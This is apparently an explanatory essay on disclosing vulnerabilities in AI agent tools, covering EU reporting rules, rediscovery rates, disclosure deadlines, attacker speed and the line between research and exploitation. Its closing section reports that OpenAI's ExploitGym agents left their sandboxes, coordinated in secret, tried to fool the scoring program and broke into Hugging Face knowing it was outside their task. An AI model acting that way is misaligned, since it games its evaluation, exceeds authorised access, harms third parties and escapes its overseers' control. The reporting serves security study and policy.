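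The postponement clause doesn't mention Article 73, so on a literal reading the reporting duty exists but no system yet counts as high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates the duty itself from 2027 and 2028. On either reading, the duty doesn't yet apply to any system, and many coding agents will never count as high-risk.

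Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track and report serious incidents, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. That part of the Act has applied since August 2025. The Act requires only that they report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's guide, attributes these deadlines to the Act, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) correctly places them in the code.

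| Who must report | What | How fast | Since or from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers of connected products | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours, 72 hours, then within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | 11 September 2026 |
| Manufacturers of connected products | Severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then within a month | 11 September 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
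| Developers of the most advanced models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 August 2025 |

A company that makes both an AI system and the general-purpose model behind it will send its incident reports on that system to the EU's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

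### The risk of a leak

Every extra organisation that receives a report could leak the flaw before a fix exists. A system that handles many reports is also an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. But their design doesn't protect the copies that recipients keep.

Telling fewer people is also risky. If the library's maintainers quietly fix the flaw for one large customer, the fix may reveal the flaw while every other product that includes the library is still vulnerable.

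Suppose 30 companies make tools with the library, and three of them serve 80% of the users. Each company that gets the full report at the start has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the fixes are ready. A leak exposes everyone. If there is no leak, only customers of the companies that heard nothing are exposed when the flaw becomes public. If the finder tells only the three large companies, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, and the expected share of users exposed is

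0.06 × 100% + 0.94 × 20% ≈ 25%

Telling all 30 at the start raises the chance of a leak to 45%. Suppose instead that the 27 smaller companies hear only shortly before publication, and that this cuts each one's chance of leaking to 0.2%.

| Who hears before publication | Chance of a leak | Expected share of users exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three large companies | 6% | 25% |
| All 30, from the start | 45% | 45% |
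| The three large companies first, the other 27 shortly before publication | 11% | 11% |

The figures are invented, and the last row assumes that the smaller companies can ship a fix at short notice. With only ten companies and the same division of users, telling all ten at the start would expose 18% on average, which is better than telling three. The objection therefore supports telling companies in stages when a flaw affects many of them, but it is a poor reason to leave them uninformed.

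Recipients also need different details. The library's maintainers need the demonstration. The cloud host may need only the affected versions and a way to block the traffic, and the hospital needs to know which keys to remove. CERT/CC may warn critical infrastructure sites before publication if it thinks they are at risk. European law lets a national incident-response team that receives a manufacturer's report delay sharing it with its counterparts for cybersecurity reasons, but only in exceptional cases.

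## Deciding when to publish and how much

Once the people who can fix a flaw know about it, the finder has to decide when to tell everyone else. Publication lets operators protect themselves by updating, revoking an agent's keys or searching old logs for signs of an attack. It also embarrasses a vendor that has been putting off a repair and lets developers of similar products look for the same mistake in their own code, but attackers can learn about the flaw from it too.

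Earlier research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch both make attacks more frequent in the short run, and that many users install patches slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI adds to the danger because one vulnerability often implies similar ones elsewhere in the program, and an attacker with a capable model can use the published fix to look for them.

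### When secrecy works

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, but the wartime slogan was that loose lips sink ships. In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of Swire's article, describes two effects of disclosure. It helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and it helps defenders if it teaches them how to fix the weakness or alerts more of them to it. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases.

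| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosing a flaw in a widely installed agent tool usually falls under "information sharing". Users need to know about the flaw, but attackers could use the same information. The finder can't avoid helping both and can only try to help the defenders first.

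Swire thought secrecy worked best against a first attack. A hidden trap may stop the first soldiers who approach a fort, but it is much less useful against someone who can easily try again and learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model has a variable, *L*, for how much an attacker learns each time.

By that standard, secrecy does little to protect a sandbox that runs on the user's own computer, because an attacker can install a copy and probe it for months without anyone noticing. It better protects a monitor on a vendor's servers, because the vendor may see the failed attempts, close the attacker's account and change the monitor.

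Swire also wrote that advocates of openness assume disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. The last assumption is weak for agent tools, because a fix protects only those who install it. But Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when software has many users, nobody can order them to update, and there is no way to warn only the honest ones, all of which was true of DeepSeek Harness.

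AI can both reduce and increase what attackers gain from an advisory. They learn less from it if their own models would have found the flaw anyway. But a model can also turn a vague advisory into an exploit that its user couldn't have written alone.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured how likely a secret flaw is to stay secret. In a report for the research organisation RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no public fix. The collection covered 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the vulnerabilities over 90 days, 5.76% over a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

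*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted how often different people reported the same flaw to the same software project. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
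| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |

These figures correct the first version of the paper, which had counted some automatically generated duplicates, and repeat reports from one person, as separate discoveries. The OpenSSL figure may still be too low. Two teams found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in that library, within days of each other, but the project's records credited only one.

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with those that became public, and they suggest that people who build exploits for private use look for different flaws by different methods. The finders in *Taking Stock* were searching the same popular products and reporting to the same places. They also had less time to find the same flaw, since people stop reporting a flaw soon after the vendor fixes it. In Chrome, the largest group of duplicates arrived within a week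 of the first report, and only 10 of 195 took more than six months.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND data and also describes the data as small and possibly unusual.

Both sets of data also predate AI-assisted searching. The programmer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day by April 2026. He said duplicates now arrived daily, which "never happened before". Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, described several groups using AI and reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported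 more than once.

The one-third figure is one developer's impression and may not hold for other projects. But the rate has very likely risen, since many finders now run similar models on the same code. The rise is probably largest for flaws that a cheap model can find quickly.

Rescorla's cost model shows how much the rate matters. If *p* is again the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, the model's condition for disclosing it can be rearranged as

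*R* ÷ *U* > 1 ÷ *p* − 1

so the table gives the smallest ratio of secret damage (*R*) to public damage (*U*) that would justify disclosure.

| Source of the rate | *p* | Secret damage must exceed public damage by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.76% | 16.4 |
| Herr and colleagues | 12.7% | 6.9 |
| Bagnall | 33% | 2.0 |
| Ablon and Bogart, 14 years | 40% | 1.5 |

None of these rates is *p* itself, because they count people who made the flaw public or reported it. But the first and last rows come from the same collection of exploits, so the length of time considered can matter more than the choice of study. A sandbox flaw that would otherwise stay in use for a decade is a strong candidate for disclosure even at the old rates.

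The short-term rate matters more for deciding how long to wait for a fix. If outsiders rediscover and disclose 0.87% of flaws within 90 days, a finder who holds 100 flaws for that long can expect about one to become public. If the rate is near Bagnall's, dozens could become public.

### Deadlines and what they assume

Finders who practise coordinated disclosure commonly set a 90-day deadline, according to Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), who studied a decade of public vulnerability records for *SoK*. They point out that the practice assumes flaws are hard enough to find that nobody else is likely to find one during the wait.

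Vendors seem to pay attention to deadlines. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerabilities to vendors, allows them 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may be using most of the time they get, or the work may take about three and a half months. Chrome's programmers are quicker. In 2026 they fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder in 16 to 26 days.

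Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for publishing flaws reported before 1 January 2027, but Anthropic has decided that this is too long. For flaws reported from that date, the company aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high-severity and 45 days if they are not, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

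Anthropic will usually wait 30 days after a patch is available before it publishes full technical details. It may publish them earlier if they are already public or would help defenders stop attacks, and later if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, the company will try to bring in an outside coordinator. These rules cover flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software and generally don't apply to reports about its own products.

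Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has followed a similar two-stage plan since 2021. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it, then waits 30 days after the fix before publishing details. In 2025 it also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. OpenAI's 2025 policy for flaws it finds in outside software set no fixed deadline, which gives maintainers more time but gives users no date by which they will be told about a flaw.

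| Organisation | Deadline for a fix | Usual wait after a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | None stated |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | None stated |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days; 7 if under attack | 30 days before details |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 or 45 days; 7 if under attack | 30 days before full details |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | None fixed | None fixed |

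One case suggests that 30 days may be too short for some open-source projects. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from Wiz Research, a security team that used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and Drupal. Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August 2026. The PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released a fix on 21 October, 58 days after the report.

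Under Anthropic's new deadline, the details would have been due on 23 September, two days after the PHP team replied. A 14-day extension would have moved the date to 7 October, still two weeks before the fix. The flaws let a stranger run code on a website without logging in, so publishing that early would have put a great many sites at risk. A shorter deadline would have done little to make the PHP team start sooner, because they hadn't looked at the report. Calling in a coordinator after 15 days might have helped more.

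Some developers want to abandon the embargo, the period when a flaw stays secret. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was "sorely tempted" to assume that others can trivially discover any flaw found with AI. Another developer, Greg Dahlman, objected that AI has made flaws much easier to find and report without making them equally easy to fix, and that shorter embargoes don't solve this.

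Bagnall adds that if AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time. This is a reason to use short embargoes that end in a joint release, which is close to what Anthropic has chosen.

### Project Glasswing's growing backlog

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, in partnership with selected organisations. Anthropic also has a public dashboard that tracks flaws its models find in open-source software. When the dashboard appeared in May, Coopersmith (2026) explained in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that it uses "disclosed" where most people would say "reported". Most of the flaws it tracked were still secret at the time.

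| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog tripled from 1,499 flaws to 4,458, even though the share patched doubled. During those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

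By November, all 1,596 reports from May and earlier had passed the standard 90-day deadline. Maintainers had patched only 629 flaws of any age, so at least 967 of those reports had no known patch. Some were probably mistaken, because Anthropic (2026) sends many reports to maintainers without an outside check. Still, if a finder with hundreds of overdue flaws publishes them all, it exposes users who can't yet get a fix, while holding them back teaches maintainers that the deadline means little.

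Checking reports before sending them to maintainers appears to help. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside security firm had reviewed, compared with 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. The two groups may differ in severity and age, so the review may not explain the whole difference. Google's Big Sleep, a much smaller AI programme that selects its reports carefully, had 82 of 87 flaws fixed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to assess, report and patch the flaws.

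The sharpest criticism came from VulnCheck about three weeks after the dashboard's launch. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted ten findings still undisclosed after 90 days, with 168 more due within a month. Anthropic's policy at the time promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but also said the company would generally wait 45 days after a patch before giving full details. Garrity found this timetable hard to follow. A distinction between some details and full details would reconcile the two rules, but neither that policy nor the new version defines the difference.

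Garrity also complained that the severity ratings came without the CVSS choices behind them, so nobody could check why Claude tended to rate flaws too high. The dashboard had left out one well-known vulnerability, which it now lists. Several patches were older than Anthropic's reports, which suggests that someone else had found those flaws first. More than 20,000 candidates were still unreported at that point, and Garrity expected other finders to reach many of them before Anthropic did, and worried that some of those finders would be attackers.

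Partners also had an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic has since allowed them to share findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers and the press, under the usual disclosure rules. But The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that 40 to 50 organisations still learn of the findings first. This is the same trade-off as telling a library's three largest customers early, except that Anthropic chooses which organisations hear first.

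### How quickly attackers follow

In March 2026 the maintainers of Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let strangers run code on a Langflow server. The security company Sysdig saw attacks about 20 hours later, although nobody had yet published a working exploit. The attackers had apparently built one from the advisory.

Public discussion of a fix can reveal enough for attackers to exploit the flaw. According to Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw suspicious requests reach a website about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for comment. The requests alone are weak evidence because automated probes hit websites all the time. But Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents a rough idea of the flaw, and they found a way to exploit it. In a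 passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he says he could have been attacking systems "well before the public patch was available".

He concludes that open-source projects have to change how they respond to flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and releases.

Attackers don't need AI to spot the vulnerability behind a public code change. "Anyone can read code commits," a Linux developer known as Trevor told iTnews. In May 2026 Trevor recognised a vulnerability this way and published a finding, without knowing that a related flaw, Dirty Frag, was under embargo for another five days. Dirty Frag's finder then disclosed it early, before all the patches were ready.

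A public fix often reveals a flaw before its CVE appears. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with a public patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of them, programmers had committed the fix before the CVE appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. During that time, anyone watching the code could see the fix, but users who rely on CVEs had no warning. The gap may be getting longer for some projects. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says that GitHub used to assign a CVE in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks.

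These cases show how fast attackers can be. Whether they have become faster in general is harder to establish, because the available measures disagree.

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Mandiant: mean time from patch to first known attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock: median time from disclosure to exploit | Zero in 2025, with most of the fall between 2018 and 2023 |
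| US government list of exploited flaws: median time from CVE to listing | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| First public exploit code: median time after the CVE | 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025, 5 days in 2026 |

A negative figure means that attacks typically began before the patch. Publication can't have caused those attacks, so Mandiant's result supports earlier warnings as much as later ones. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which analyses the Zero Day Clock data, doesn't attribute the fall to AI agents, because most of it happened before they were in use.

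The other two rows come from Lbath and colleagues, who found no noticeable acceleration since capable agents arrived. They suggest that attackers may not yet use AI at scale, or may use it in ways that don't show up in the records. Official lists include only detected attacks, and the 2026 data on listed attacks cover CVEs published up to mid-July.

The typical gap between notice and attack was already short before AI agents, and there is little sign yet that they have shortened it further. But the finder of any particular flaw can't count on having that much time. The same study reports that Mythos Preview built browser exploits from public patches within hours, and anyone can download models that have done similar work.

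### What a 30-day delay buys

The benefit of holding back details of a flaw depends on how fast users update and how much attackers can learn from the patch. Suppose 10,000 computers run an agent tool with a flaw. The vendor releases a fix, and every 10 days half of the remaining unpatched computers install it. An installation-day is one computer left unpatched for one day.

If the finder publishes full details with the patch, attackers can use them for the whole time that users take to update. The total exposure is

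10,000 × 10 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 144,000 installation-days

If the finder waits 30 days to publish the details, only 1,250 computers are still unpatched by then, and the remaining exposure is about 18,000, seven-eighths less than it would be with no delay.

If attackers can rebuild the exploit from the patch in a day, the exposure is about 135,000 installation-days even if the finder never publishes the details. Delaying publication therefore reduces exposure by less than 10,000 installation-days.

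Real users are often slower to update than those in the example. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which half of the vulnerable computers had the patch after 27 days if the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days if users had to act. British government figures from 2023, cited in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), suggest that 10% of devices may still lack a patch after four months. At a steady rate, half of the remaining unpatched devices would update every 36 days.

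| Days for half to update | Details with the patch | Details after 30 days | Attackers rebuild it in a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 144,000 | 18,000 | 135,000 |
| 27 | 390,000 | 180,000 | 380,000 |
| 41 | 592,000 | 356,000 | 582,000 |

When updates are slow, delaying publication by 30 days removes only 40 to 54% of the exposure, even against attackers who learn nothing from the patch. A fixed delay works better for software that updates itself than for software that administrators update by hand.

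Some attackers can rebuild an exploit themselves, but many criminals wait for someone else to publish one. If each group accounts for half of the likely attacks, the delay in the 10-day example removes about 47% of the exposure. The delay is still worthwhile, but that share will shrink as capable models become cheaper.

Faster updating helps against both groups. If the number of unpatched computers halved every five days instead of every ten, the exposure to attackers who need only a day would fall from about 135,000 installation-days to 63,000. A vendor would therefore protect its users better by turning on automatic updates than by pressing the finder to delay publication for another month.

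The example leaves out the benefits of publishing. Administrators who read a clear account of what an attacker could do may update sooner, and they will know what to look for in their logs. The example also assumes that users install the fix themselves. With a hosted agent, there is much less reason to withhold details once the vendor has repaired its servers.

### How much detail to publish

A finder can release information in stages, and people who favour disclosure don't generally want to disclose everything. Yet people arguing over timing often treat publication as all or nothing, which David Byrden called "an unhelpful oversimplification" in a 2004 reply to a summary of Swire's article (Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*).

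| What the public gets | What defenders can do with it | What attackers gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice that a product has a flaw | Prepare to update | A place to search |
| Advisory with affected versions and the fix | Update | A reason to compare the old and new code |
| Temporary protection and signs of an attack | Protect unpatched systems, check logs | Hints about the method |
| Explanation of the programming mistake | Check the fix, correct similar code | Much of what they need |
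| Working exploit | Test their own systems | A ready-made attack |

On the day a patch is released, the best choice is usually to publish an advisory that includes temporary protective measures. This gives operators nearly everything they need to act. A full explanation mainly helps developers and researchers, who can wait a few weeks for it. A working exploit helps defenders least, because most operators can check a version number to see whether they are affected. An exploit is more useful when the vendor denies that the flaw exists or when nobody can tell which systems have it.

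The stages offer less protection than the table suggests if an AI agent can get from an early stage to the last. Langflow's attackers seem to have needed only the advisory. When a short notice is likely to be enough for an attack, the finder gains little by leaving out the explanation, and operators lose information that could help them judge the problem's urgency.

Even a notice with no technical content can make it easier to catch a finder who later changes their account of a flaw. For each finding, Anthropic's dashboard lists a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can compute it again and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The company adds the severity after it has told the maintainer, and the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure period ends. Such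 a notice doesn't help users protect themselves in the meantime.

A finder can also show sensitive evidence only to an outside evaluator. In October 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report with access to examples withheld from the public, and judged the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers then learn the conclusion without the details that would help an attacker, but they have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

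When an attack relies on both planted text and a faulty permission check, the finder can explain the check once the vendor has fixed it. The planted text, however, may keep working for months against the same model and perhaps against rival products, so the finder can publish the success rate and the number of attempts but give the text only to the affected developers.

Timing is harder for by-design findings, because the vendor has already refused to fix them and a deadline won't add pressure. Waiting longer only keeps users from protecting themselves. The finder should still let the vendor correct any errors in the report, then publish which settings are dangerous and how to avoid them, but leave out the exploit. CERT/CC did much the same for MS-Agent when no patch arrived.

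## Telling responsible disclosure from harmful exploitation

A working exploit lets a vendor reproduce a flaw or a thief take advantage of it. The discovery alone rarely shows whether the finder is responsible or malicious, so they have to be judged by how they tested and what they did next.

### Six marks of responsible conduct

Laws, bounty rules and disclosure policies differ in detail, but most of them look for the same six things.

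| Mark | What it asks of the finder | Necessary or only evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Own the system, or have permission from someone entitled to give it | Necessary for a deliberate test |
| Limited access | Go no further than the proof needs | Necessary |
| No harm to third parties | Keep other people's data and systems out of the test | Necessary, where the harm was foreseeable |
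| Prompt reporting | Tell someone who can act | Reporting is necessary; speed is evidence |
| No threats or demands | Never make silence or safety depend on payment | Necessary |
| Useful publication | Help defenders more than attackers | Evidence |

Someone who finds a flaw by accident can still act responsibly without authorisation. For example, a customer who opens an ordinary link and sees another customer's files can close the page and report the problem.

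The amount of access needed to prove a flaw depends on the claim. One harmless file outside the sandbox is enough to show that an agent can leave it, and reading someone's email there would add no further proof.

How quickly a finder reports a flaw is evidence of intent, but not proof, because delay can have innocent causes. A finder may spend two weeks making sure the flaw is real, which looks very different from spending two weeks offering it to buyers. Finders must also predict the effect of publication, and honest people disagree about how long to wait and how much to reveal, so a bad prediction alone doesn't prove bad faith.

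Some conduct is neither responsible disclosure nor harmful exploitation, such as finding a flaw on one's own laptop and telling nobody. Exploitation becomes harmful when someone uses a flaw to take or damage something, or to gain power over someone.

### The Uber case

Joseph Sullivan became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, was investigating a data breach there. The appeals judge McKeown (2025) recounts in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that hackers got into Uber's data again in autumn 2016, in much the same way, and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

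Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through the company's bug bounty. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research and omitted that they had downloaded anything. Sullivan also approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted such data, although some of the data exposed in the breach was unencrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had taken no data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

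The hackers had no permission, and they took hundreds of thousands of records when one would have proved the flaw. The payment was also unusually large. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026), written by Sullivan's lawyers, reports that Uber's public bounty program paid about $345,000 for some 160 flaws in its first 100 days, or roughly $2,200 each. The hackers got about 46 times that. A large reward isn't suspicious in itself, since OpenAI now offers as much for an exceptional flaw, but Uber was also paying the hackers to delete the data and keep quiet.

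One of the hackers pleaded guilty to a hacking charge in 2019. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a serious crime one knows about. He received three years' probation in 2023, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

Sullivan's lawyers, however, say that the chief executive at the time approved the payment and that 31 other employees knew of the incident, including two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC matter. They also quote the sentencing judge, who called the payment and the agreement "part of the ability to solve the problem". His lawyers selected this evidence, but it does suggest that Sullivan wanted to contain the damage as well as hide it.

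On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no crime to conceal. At the hearing, his lawyer said nobody had been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement, while McKeown objected to "retroactive pasting over" (Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*). The court held that access must be authorised when it happens, and upheld the conviction in 2025.

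The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). Sullivan had asked it to consider only the jury instructions on obstruction, so the refusal doesn't indicate the Court's view on bug bounties, and the appeals court's ruling on authorisation stands.

Companies can still pay finders generously. But if a finder has taken personal data, the company should treat the event as a breach and have its lawyers work out whom it must tell, whether or not it pays a reward.

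### Intention and conduct

The drivers went about a year without knowing that strangers had copied their licence numbers. That remains true even if Sullivan was trying to recover the data before it spread, as someone who judged him by his intentions might say in his defence.

The argument for considering intention is that a researcher and a thief may both open one file outside a sandbox, but for opposite reasons. Treating them alike would be unfair to the researcher and discourage other researchers. The Justice Department's definition of good faith therefore covers a person's purpose as well as how they worked.

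It is hard to verify what someone who finds a flaw intends to do with it, and they can easily lie about it. Their intentions can also change, for instance if they meant to report the flaw but are then offered a lot of money for it. Their conduct is easier to check because it leaves logs, files and messages.

It makes most sense to ask first whether the conduct stayed within the limits of a test and, if it did, to consider intention. Copying 600,000 records goes far beyond any test, whatever the reason. A person who opened one file may have been a careful researcher or a thief who was interrupted, so their notes and their next message matter a great deal in judging which. Intention can also reasonably affect the punishment, even when it doesn't excuse the act.

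### Four hard cases

OX Security ran commands on six live platforms to confirm a flaw for its report on MCP. Anthropic could not have given permission for this, because the platforms belonged to other companies. If those companies had agreed, the test was ordinary security work. If they hadn't, it was unauthorized, though using a harmless command and reporting the flaw promptly would count in OX Security's favour.

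Finders test live services because vendors often dismiss a laboratory demonstration as unrealistic. Only a test on the real service can show whether its operator has added protection that the finder doesn't know about. But when anyone can install the product, a finder can learn most of what they need by testing a private copy with default settings. Yibelo's team showed similar restraint in Vercel's challenge by keeping the most intrusive part of its test in its own laboratory.

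OX Security also published its MCP findings after Anthropic had declined to change the kits. Suppose a finder goes further and publishes a working exploit for behaviour the vendor calls intended. The vendor has little basis for complaint, since it has said there is no flaw to keep secret. But the exploit puts users of products built on the vendor's software at risk, and they had no part in the dispute.

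A finder may need working code to prove that a flaw is real, but an independent reviewer or a coordinator such as CERT/CC can run that code privately and confirm the result. Releasing the exploit publicly would be reckless if many people couldn't yet protect themselves, though it wouldn't be the same as attacking them.

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments. Suppose a finder discovers a sandbox escape on their own computer and sells it to a broker who requires secrecy. The finder had the right to run the test, accessed no one else's data and threatened no one. But the vendor isn't told, so the flaw stays unfixed for as long as the buyer can keep it secret. Ablon and Bogart found that the private exploits they studied often stayed secret for years.

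Finders who sell a flaw usually can't check who the final customer is or control what that customer does, so the sale is not responsible disclosure. Whether it contributes to harm depends on the buyer, which may be a police force with a warrant, as sellers fairly point out. They are also right that they owe the vendor no free work, but finders can be paid and still disclose responsibly. The Zero Day Initiative pays them and passes their discoveries to the vendors.

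Asking whether a company has a bounty is harmless, but a finder who writes "pay me, or I will publish" is making a threat, even if the flaw is real and the price is modest. A finder who makes no threat but won't explain the flaw without payment falls between the two. Users remain exposed while the two sides bargain, and HackerOne's safe harbour may not protect a finder who withholds details this way.

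A disclosure deadline differs from extortion because the vendor can meet it by fixing the flaw and cannot pay for more time, though both threaten publication if the vendor doesn't act. Uber, by contrast, paid for silence about a breach. McKeown worried that if companies could authorise access afterwards, hackers would steal data, demand a ransom and then insist on immunity as part of the deal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

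In July 2026, no person chose the target. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability.

The agents were each instructed to attack an assigned program through one specified vulnerability, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI could authorise those attacks, but it had not authorised the agents to attack its own internal systems, and it had no power to authorise an attack on Hugging Face.

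OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decide they needn't stop it |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, take it offline, add restrictions and report the flaw to its maker |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
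| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part publicly |

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets.

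Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate with one another, which the test was not designed to allow. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its exercises can't be solved by the intended route. Agents that had received such exercises worked together on ways to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how that program worked.

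Hugging Face had described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues think clues about the scoring mattered more than the answers. This is plausible, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

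The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to an excerpt in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

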